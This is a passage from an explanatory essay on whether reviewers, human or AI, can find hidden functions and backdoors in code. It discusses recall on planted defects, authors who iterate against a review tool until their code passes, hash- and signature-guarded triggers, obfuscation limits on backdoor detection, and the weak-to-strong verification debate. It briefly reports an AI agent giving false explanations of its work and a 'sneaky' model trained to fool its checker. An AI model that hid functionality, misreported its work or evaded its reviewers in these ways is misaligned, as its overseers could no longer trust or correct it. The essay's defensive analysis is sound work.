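The estimate also applies only to hidden functions that resemble the planted ones. In CyberDual, Sonnet 5 missed 2.3% of the defects in single changes written for an assigned task and 24.4% of those in batches. A team that planted only single-change defects would underestimate its miss rate about tenfold if its real defects were in batches.

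Less obvious differences also matter. Among changes that were supposed to include a regression test, which checks that an old bug has not returned, Sonnet 5 missed 34% of the defects in those that left the test out and 5% in those that kept all of it. Many of the changes without the test were also incomplete fixes, so the missing test may not be the cause. Who writes the planted items also matters. In the batches, Sonnet 5 missed 14% of the defects that GPT-6-Sol had written and 37% of those that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had written in Claude Code. It would be sensible to plant several kinds of item by several authors and report recall on each separately.

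### Rare targets

Human reviewers also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues in which the miss rate in a simulated baggage-screening task rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Targets are rare in many real searches too. Breast screening in North America, for example, finds about three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

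*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer that nothing was there, but their ability to tell a target from a harmless object did not reliably change. Radiologists and security officers did not differ reliably from novices. Smaller studies found larger effects, which may be a sign of publication bias, so the true shift could be smaller than the average. The shift was also larger when people got feedback after every answer, which code reviewers seldom get.

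The participants in these studies looked at pictures and letters on a screen, not code or contracts. Still, a reader who has approved 500 harmless changes in a row is probably more likely to miss a flaw in the next one than a reader who expects a flaw in every second change. If the miss rate rises from 10% to 40%, about the range in the literature, a clean report is roughly four times weaker as evidence that nothing is hidden. The recall measured in an exercise like Hack-a-Vote, where every auditor knew that somebody had tampered with the code, is therefore a poor guide to routine review.

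It isn't clear whether the rarity of hidden functionality affects AI reviewers. Yang and colleagues told their AI reviewers that most changes were safe, but didn't test them without that sentence.

Many countries require airports to test baggage screeners during their normal work with planted images of threats. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) describe the system, called Threat Image Projection, in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. It adds a picture of a gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, and a screener who spots it learns immediately that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below the standard have to take more training.

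Becker and colleagues tested whether planted items also help people find real targets. Students searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. When the researchers mixed 50 test displays, each containing a T, into 250 ordinary ones, students found a larger share of the real Ts without raising more false alarms. In a second experiment, students searched for two different letters. When all the test displays contained one letter, students got no better at finding the other. Planted items therefore measure and improve detection only of things like themselves.

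Becker and colleagues list several other remedies that failed, including forced delays and an eye tracker that showed people which parts of the display they had not yet looked at. Having a second person search has given mixed results. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening, so a team with two good readers may gain little from planted items except a measure of how much they miss.

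### Authors who know the review method

Planted items usually overstate recall against an author who can try out the review before submitting anything. Suppose a tool catches 91% of hidden functions and always gives the same verdict on the same code. An author with access to it discards every version that it catches and submits one that passes. If the tool's verdicts on different versions are independent, at least one of ten versions will pass in

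1 − 0.91¹⁰ ≈ 61%

of cases. The tool stops this author only 39% of the time, although its recall on planted items is still 91%. Real versions would resemble each other, which lowers the 61%, but an author who learns from each failure would do better than these independent attempts.

Yang and colleagues point out that an attacker can test an automated reviewer cheaply and often. The attackers in their study never saw the reviewers' instructions, so the reviewers would probably catch less than the reported 85% to 91% if the author had the same tool. An AI system may already be in that position if the team reviews its code with the same model that wrote it.

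A team can get a more realistic detection rate by giving the people or agents who write the planted items full access to the review tool and letting them revise until they are satisfied. It can also keep authors from knowing part of the review in advance, for example by choosing the second reviewer at random after the code arrives. Both methods take more work than using a standard set of planted items, but a standard set loses its value once an author has seen it or a model has been trained on it.

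### What a clean report should state

"We found nothing" leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge it. A useful report would fit in a short table, like this invented one:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Text examined | Source code of version 2.3, 61,200 lines, without the binary or build scripts |
| Compared with | The user's original request and the manual |
| Method | Two AI reviewers from different companies, then one person reading the login and network code |
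| Not examined | 1,140 lines that no reviewer opened, and one file that an AI reviewer refused to read |
| Recall on planted items | 17 of 20 undeclared network connections, and 4 of 10 effects spread over several files |
| False alarms | 3 of 40 clean changes |
| Result | No undisclosed behaviour found |

The report gives no overall probability that the program is clean, because that depends on how much the reader trusted the program beforehand. Readers can put their own assumption into the formula. For example, a reader who thought each of the two planted kinds had a 0.5% chance of being present would now, ignoring false alarms, put the first at about 0.08% and the second at 0.3%. The second kind, effects spread over several files, makes up about four fifths of the remaining risk, so one more review would be most useful there. A single recall figure for all 30 planted items, 70%, would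 not have shown where the remaining risk lies.

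## Which hidden behaviour cannot be found at all?

Better tools and more reviewers raise recall, but some hidden behaviour would escape all of them. Mathematicians have proved that no single procedure can judge every program correctly, and cryptography can protect a trigger so well that no test will ever hit it. Most of these results apply only when the reviewer has to judge whatever the author submits, so a reviewer who is allowed to reject a program has more options.

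### Rice's theorem

A property of a program is semantic if it depends only on what the program does, not on how it is written. "Uploads the user's files" is a semantic property, while "contains the word *upload*" is not. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation that if some programs have a semantic property and others lack it, no procedure can check arbitrary programs for that property and always finish with the correct answer.

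The proof builds on the halting problem, the question of whether a program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing had already shown that no procedure answers this correctly in every case. Suppose somebody had written one, called `halts(p, x)`. Another programmer could then use it in this function:

```python
def contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        while True: pass      # run forever
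```

When `contrary` receives its own code as input, it runs forever if `halts` predicts that it will stop, and stops if `halts` predicts that it will run forever. The prediction is wrong either way, so `halts` can't exist.

Now suppose that a reviewer had a perfect detector for file uploads. To learn whether some program M stops on an input x, the reviewer could write a new program and give it to the detector:

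```python
def new_program():
    simulate(M, x)      # M has no network access here
    upload(files)
```

The new program uploads the files if and only if M stops, so the detector's answer would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same argument works with other behaviour in place of the upload, so there is no perfect detector for undisclosed telnet servers or second passwords either.

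Turing's argument assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with *n* bits of memory has only 2ⁿ states, so a program that receives no outside input must stop or repeat a state within 2ⁿ steps. This limit is too large to be useful in practice, since 2ⁿ is about 10²⁴⁶⁶ for a single kilobyte of memory.

Under Rice's theorem, a detector that always answers can't have both 100% recall and no false alarms across all possible programs, but it can have either one. A cautious detector rejects every program it can't show to be clean. For example, it might reject any program that contains a network call. That would be a false alarm if the call came after `if 1 + 1 == 3`, where it would never run, but the detector would miss no uploads if its rule covered every way to reach the network. Type checkers, which stop a program from adding a number to a name, also reject some programs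 that would run without errors.

Another way around the theorem is to restrict the programs. If a language allows only loops with a fixed number of rounds, every program in it stops, and Turing's argument no longer applies. The programming newsletter Computer Things makes a similar point, that perfect bug finders are impossible in general but may be possible for a specific domain and kinds of input. A reviewer can also ask the author to supply a proof and reject the program if the proof fails, since Rice's theorem doesn't rule out checking a proof.

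The theorem rules out a method that works on every program, but still allows proofs about particular ones. Alfonseca and colleagues used a version of the argument in a paper on whether anyone could contain a superintelligent AI, and popular summaries presented the paper as showing that nobody can design a complex AI system without unintended consequences. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a research centre at Cambridge, objects that this doesn't follow, and that the same reasoning would make formal verification pointless. The verified seL4 kernel is a good counterexample, because its developers wrote it with the proof in mind.

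Hidden behaviour is also easier to confirm than to rule out. A tester could run a program on all possible inputs in parallel, a few steps at a time. If any input causes an upload, the tester will eventually see it. If none does, the search may never end, so the tester may never learn that the program is clean. The Alignment Forum's entry on *Rice's theorem* describes the same procedure for finding out whether a function returns an answer for at least one input.

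### Triggers that no test will reach

Testing every possible value of a hidden trigger can take a very long time, even for a simple program. At a million tries a second, one computer would need about 585,000 years to test every value of a 64-bit trigger. A million computers would need about seven months, so a government might be able to do it. With a 128-bit trigger, the same million computers would need about 10¹⁹ years.

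Fuzzers can avoid this search when a program compares its input directly with a fixed value, because they can guess the value one byte at a time. A cryptographic hash prevents that. A hash function turns any input into a number of fixed length, often 256 bits. The number is quick to compute, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the input from it. A program that stores only the hash of a secret phrase can therefore recognise the phrase without containing it.

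A fuzzer can still split the comparison of the two hashes into bytes, and about one guess in 256 will match the first byte. But changing one letter of the input changes the whole hash unpredictably, so the fuzzer can't keep the byte it has matched while it looks for the next. Copying the stored hash into the input doesn't work either, because the program would hash that too. Symbolic execution can express the condition exactly, but the solver would have to reverse the hash function to satisfy it.

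A digital signature is harder still. The program contains a public key, which can check a signature but can't produce one. Somebody who reads the program still can't set off the hidden function, because that takes a private key that only the attacker has. The xz backdoor has a check of this kind, which is why Kokkonis and colleagues left it out of ROSA's benchmark. They suggest static analysis might help by identifying such suspicious obstacles, but they did not try it.

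Anyone can read the check in the program, so a reviewer who doesn't know the trigger phrase can still notice and question an unexplained hash comparison in front of a block of code. The reviewer can often learn more by changing a copy of the program so that the check always succeeds, then running it in a sandbox. This would work on a version of sudo that stored only a hash of `let_me_in`. It fails if the guarded code is encrypted and the phrase is also the decryption key. The reviewer then knows that the program can decrypt and run hidden code, but not what that code does.

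Finding instructions that nobody but the author can read is often enough to decide whether to use a program. Few programs have a good reason to run such instructions, so a reviewer can reject the program without working out what they do.

Ordinary software also contains checks that look like this. Login systems compare hashes, and automatic updaters check a signature and then install whatever came with it. An updater lets the holder of a private key run new code on every user's machine, and it differs from a backdoor mainly in being documented. No review of the current program can find a function that an update will add next month, so a reviewer can only insist on reviewing each update before it is installed.

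A document can have a trigger that readers can see but can't evaluate. Suppose a contract lets the supplier double its price "if the customer's main bank changes its name". This looks like a harmless oddity unless the reader knows, as the supplier does, that the bank will merge in March. Studying the text alone would not reveal the effect, but asking what the clause is for or striking it out might.

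### What obfuscation can hide

Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it does the same thing but is hard to understand. Programmers have many informal ways to do this, and analysts have often undone them. Cryptographers wanted to know whether a program could be made provably impossible to understand.

The most ambitious form of obfuscation would ensure that anything a person could work out from a program's text in reasonable time, they could also work out by running the program without seeing its text. Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no obfuscator can do this for every program. They constructed functions that output a secret when their input is a program that behaves like the function itself. Anyone who has the program's text, however scrambled, can feed the program to itself and read the secret, but someone who can only run it has no such program to enter.

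This is only mildly good news for reviewers. The programs in the proof were constructed specifically for it, and the theorem doesn't show that a reviewer can understand any particular obfuscated program.

Barak and colleagues also defined a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size behave identically on every input, nobody should be able to tell in reasonable time which one an obfuscated version came from. In 2021 Jain, Lin and Sahai showed how to build such an obfuscator from well-studied assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard, but it is still far too slow for ordinary software.

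Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, used this tool to prove a limit on detecting backdoors. They describe a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses a function *f* that answers yes or no, and a distribution of ordinary inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger *x*\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* that gives the wrong answer on *x*\*, but differs from *f* on at most a share *ε* of ordinary inputs.
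4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, and has to decide which.

The defender can read the whole function and only has to judge whether one given input is the trigger. Christiano and colleagues chose this task because it is easier than finding the trigger, which Goldwasser and colleagues had shown in 2022 can be infeasible. For certain kinds of machine learning model, an attacker can plant a backdoor so that nobody can tell the altered model from a clean one in reasonable time, even with full access to both.

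The paper's results in favour of defenders also depend on the trigger being random. If attackers could choose the trigger, they could make the clean and backdoored functions interchangeable, and no defence would work. Real attackers do choose their triggers, so these results don't carry over directly to a phrase like `let_me_in`. The limits the paper finds on defence still apply, because an attacker with more freedom is only harder to stop.

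With unlimited computing time, the defender usually wins if *ε* is small enough. How small depends on the VC dimension of the class of functions that the attacker may use, meaning the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The rules "say yes to every number above *t*" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule can say yes to 3 and no to 5. For a VC dimension *d*, the proof gives the defender a chance of error of at most about

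15 × *d* × *ε*.

If *d* is 100 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, that is 0.15%. The defender tests the function on some ordinary inputs, uses the results to predict what a normal function would return on the suspicious input, and compares that prediction with the actual output. Repeating this with fresh samples and taking a majority vote removes most errors caused by unlucky samples. ROSA is roughly similar in that it compares an input's effects with those of ordinary inputs.

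For rich classes of functions, this defence takes far too long. Christiano and colleagues proved that if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no defender with a realistic amount of time can do noticeably better than a coin toss against small programs in general. (A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography assumes that such functions exist.) The attacker in the proof starts with a function whose answers look random to anyone without its secret key. Three versions of it are enough for the argument:

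| Version, before obfuscation | Key inside the program | Answer on the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Full key | Right, computed from the key |
| Intermediate | Key that doesn't work on the trigger | Right, written in separately |
| Backdoored | Key that doesn't work on the trigger | Wrong, written in separately |

The original and intermediate versions behave identically, so nobody can tell them apart after obfuscation. The intermediate and backdoored versions differ in one hardcoded answer, and the weakened key doesn't reveal which answer is right. A defender therefore can't tell the original from the backdoored version, because that would require detecting one of these two changes.

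This is a strong result, but it concerns a strange program whose answers look like coin tosses, so nobody could recognise a wrong one by looking at it. Sudo is different, because anyone who types `let_me_in` and gets an administrator's powers can see that something is wrong. The defender in the game also has no description of what the function should do. A reviewer who had both a description and the trigger could often run the program and compare its output with the description. But outside the game nobody gives the reviewer the trigger, which puts the reviewer in the position that Goldwasser and colleagues described.

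Backdoors are easy to detect in some simple kinds of program, such as decision trees. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches an answer. A random input reaches a given answer *k* questions down with probability 2⁻ᵏ. If a tree has 1,000 possible answers, the chance of needing 30 or more questions is at most 1,000 / 2³⁰, or about one in a million. A backdoor that affects almost no inputs has to involve an answer at about that depth, so the defender can check a suspicious input by counting the questions the program asks. This takes no longer than running the program once. The defence assumes that all inputs are equally likely. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether an efficient defence exists for circuits with few layers, which are a richer class.

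### Refusing code that nobody can read

A reviewer can send back an obfuscated program and ask for one that a person can follow. A commenter on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a post by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, gives the same reply to Rice's theorem. The commenter says that if he asks for a program that halts and can't tell whether the one he gets does, he will "just send it back". He can do this because he needs only one program that he can understand, while the theorem concerns a procedure that has to be right about every program.

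A person who refuses any code they can't read will reject some honest code, as the cautious detector does. Heavily optimised mathematics and the output of another program can be very hard to read, and the test files in xz were full of unreadable data for a legitimate reason. People can't read neural networks either, so refusing unreadable programs would mean giving up neural networks.

For ordinary software, a rule against intricate code seems to add little work, especially when an AI system is the author. An AI agent can rewrite 2,000 lines for clarity in minutes, whereas a human contributor may resent being asked. Sumner's ban on long-winded workarounds in the port of Bun was such a rule. Kokkonis and colleagues think that tools like theirs push attackers towards more intricate backdoors, which are also more noticeable. If so, the rule and a good fuzzer would complement each other, because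 the rule would help exclude backdoors written to evade the fuzzer.

Refusing code works less well against a deliberate flaw that looks like a mistake. Code with a missing check can be short, tidy and legible, so reviewers may have no reason to send it back until somebody notices the omission. Researchers sometimes call such flaws bugdoors. Kokkonis and colleagues point out that whoever plants a bugdoor can deny it more plausibly, but that established bug-finding tools can also find it. Those tools work much better on flaws that crash the program or corrupt its memory than on a missing permission check, which lets the program run smoothly while doing what the attacker wanted. The CyberDual trial showed that even memory flaws can get past several reviewers.

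A careless author and a malicious one can submit identical text, so no method that examines only the text can always determine whether a flaw was deliberate. A reviewer can fix the flaw without knowing the motive, but the motive would affect how closely to read the author's other work.

### Can a weaker reader check a stronger writer?

None of these results depends on the author being cleverer than the reviewer. Many AI safety researchers worry about that case but disagree about how bad it is.

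Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI ruin*, argued that people can't rely on inspecting the output of an AI system capable enough to prevent a global catastrophe. He claimed that no output is both powerful enough to do that and simple enough for people to check. A system that is better than people in some field considers options that they don't, and they can't foresee all the consequences of what it proposes. It might also deceive them.

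This argument is stronger for plans than for programs, because a plan takes effect in a world that nobody fully understands. Reviewers can run a sorting function, confine it and sometimes prove it correct, however clever its author was. Among programs, the argument is strongest for those that act on the world in complicated ways, because a reviewer must judge their consequences as well as their code.

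Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind the backdoor game, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that the claim was "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He thinks research and development in almost every field shows that checking a result is much easier than producing it. One example from the discussion that followed is that a program is easier to check than to write if you can use it, and if its author clearly explains what they did and why and writes good tests.

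Two of those three conditions, the explanations and the tests, depend on an honest author, and the explanations from the agent in AISI's incident were false. Christiano's examples are persuasive about checking whether a program does its job, but a hidden function usually doesn't interfere with that job. The same problem affects Wei's example in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, that a site like Instagram takes a team years to build but very little time to check. The site would still pass that check if it also copied everyone's messages to a stranger.

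In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth uses the halting problem to argue against the claim that checking is generally easier than solving. Writing a program that halts is trivial, but no procedure can verify halting for every program. He thinks people believe checking is easy because they have in mind problems like equations, whose solutions are easy to test. Checking is easier than solving among problems that are easy to check, but he calls this a rather less impressive claim.

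The example proves less than it seems to, because a reviewer can ask the author for evidence along with the answer. As one commenter points out, anyone can multiply two large primes, but if they are large enough, someone who sees only the product can't, in practice, confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. The check is quick if the author also has to provide the primes. Similarly, an author who wrote a program that halts usually knows why it does and can explain it.

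What makes hidden functionality harder is the kind of claim that needs checking. Compare these two:

- *The program has a hidden function.* Some input makes it do something that its description leaves out.
- *The program is clean.* No input does.

A single input can prove that a program has a hidden function, and anyone can check by running it. Proving that the program has no hidden function means ruling out every input, which usually can't be done with a short piece of evidence. In the discussion under Wentworth's post, one side argues that correct reports of security flaws are easy to confirm, so people can use AI systems to find flaws and check the reports. Another commenter answers that this only produces a list of problems to fix. When the AI stops reporting problems, people still have to decide whether to believe that none are left.

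Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, made the case for AI critics in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. He expects people to have great difficulty evaluating a whole code base written by a model, because it may contain many subtle bugs. But if another model points to a possible bug, deciding whether it is real is much easier than finding it. Linux maintainers who have received Sashiko's comments might agree when the bug is real, but object that each false report takes time to dismiss.

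Nobody knows how often a flaw stays hard to recognise after someone has explained it. A commenter who looked at entries to the Underhanded C Contest, where programmers compete to write innocent-looking code that misbehaves, found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out, and he asked for counterexamples. Someone replied that people would mostly fail to notice counterexamples if they existed, so not having seen any is weak evidence that there are none. He answered that the question can still be studied by looking for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm.

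The trials of reviewers offer some evidence here, though they weren't designed for it. Some of the student auditors at Rice and some of the AI reviewers in CyberDual found the altered code but didn't recognise the problem. However, the optimists assume that reviewers are given a correct explanation of the flaw, and nobody gave these reviewers one. It would be fairly simple to run a trial that gave readers a correct explanation and timed how long they took to be convinced.

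Wentworth returned to the subject in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. His best guess was that most of his disagreements with Christiano about AI stem from their disagreement about how easy it is to verify solutions. Commenters said this could be tested but would take a lot of work, because someone would have to investigate many everyday products and claims in depth to learn how many have flaws their users never noticed.

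In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI expected future models to write millions of lines of code that even experts would find very hard to understand. Since no such models existed, they used a weak model in place of the human supervisor. They trained GPT-4 on the answers of a model about as capable as GPT-2, including its mistakes. GPT-4 became considerably more accurate than the weaker model, and an improved training method brought it close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks.

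That is encouraging for getting good work from a model that its supervisor can't fully judge, but it is weak evidence about detection. GPT-4 was not trying to hide anything, and the weak model never had to find a flaw in its work. The Rust version of Bun is partly the kind of code the prediction described, though so far the difficulty seems to be its length.

In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI also tried to train models to write easier-to-check solutions to primary-school mathematics problems. When they trained a model only to get the right answer, people found its solutions harder to evaluate. They then trained a small model to judge solutions, and rewarded a larger one for correct solutions that the small model accepted. People with limited time became better at checking the larger model's solutions, although it was somewhat less accurate than the model trained only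 to get the right answer.

The training also included a "sneaky" version of the larger model, which was rewarded for wrong solutions that the small model accepted. As training went on, people became worse at catching its mistakes. The method therefore makes honest work easier to check but gives much less protection against an author who is trying to deceive. It also relied on an answer key to decide which solutions were correct. To apply it to undisclosed behaviour in a long program, the researchers would first need a key to the hidden functions, which would mean finding them some other way or planting them.
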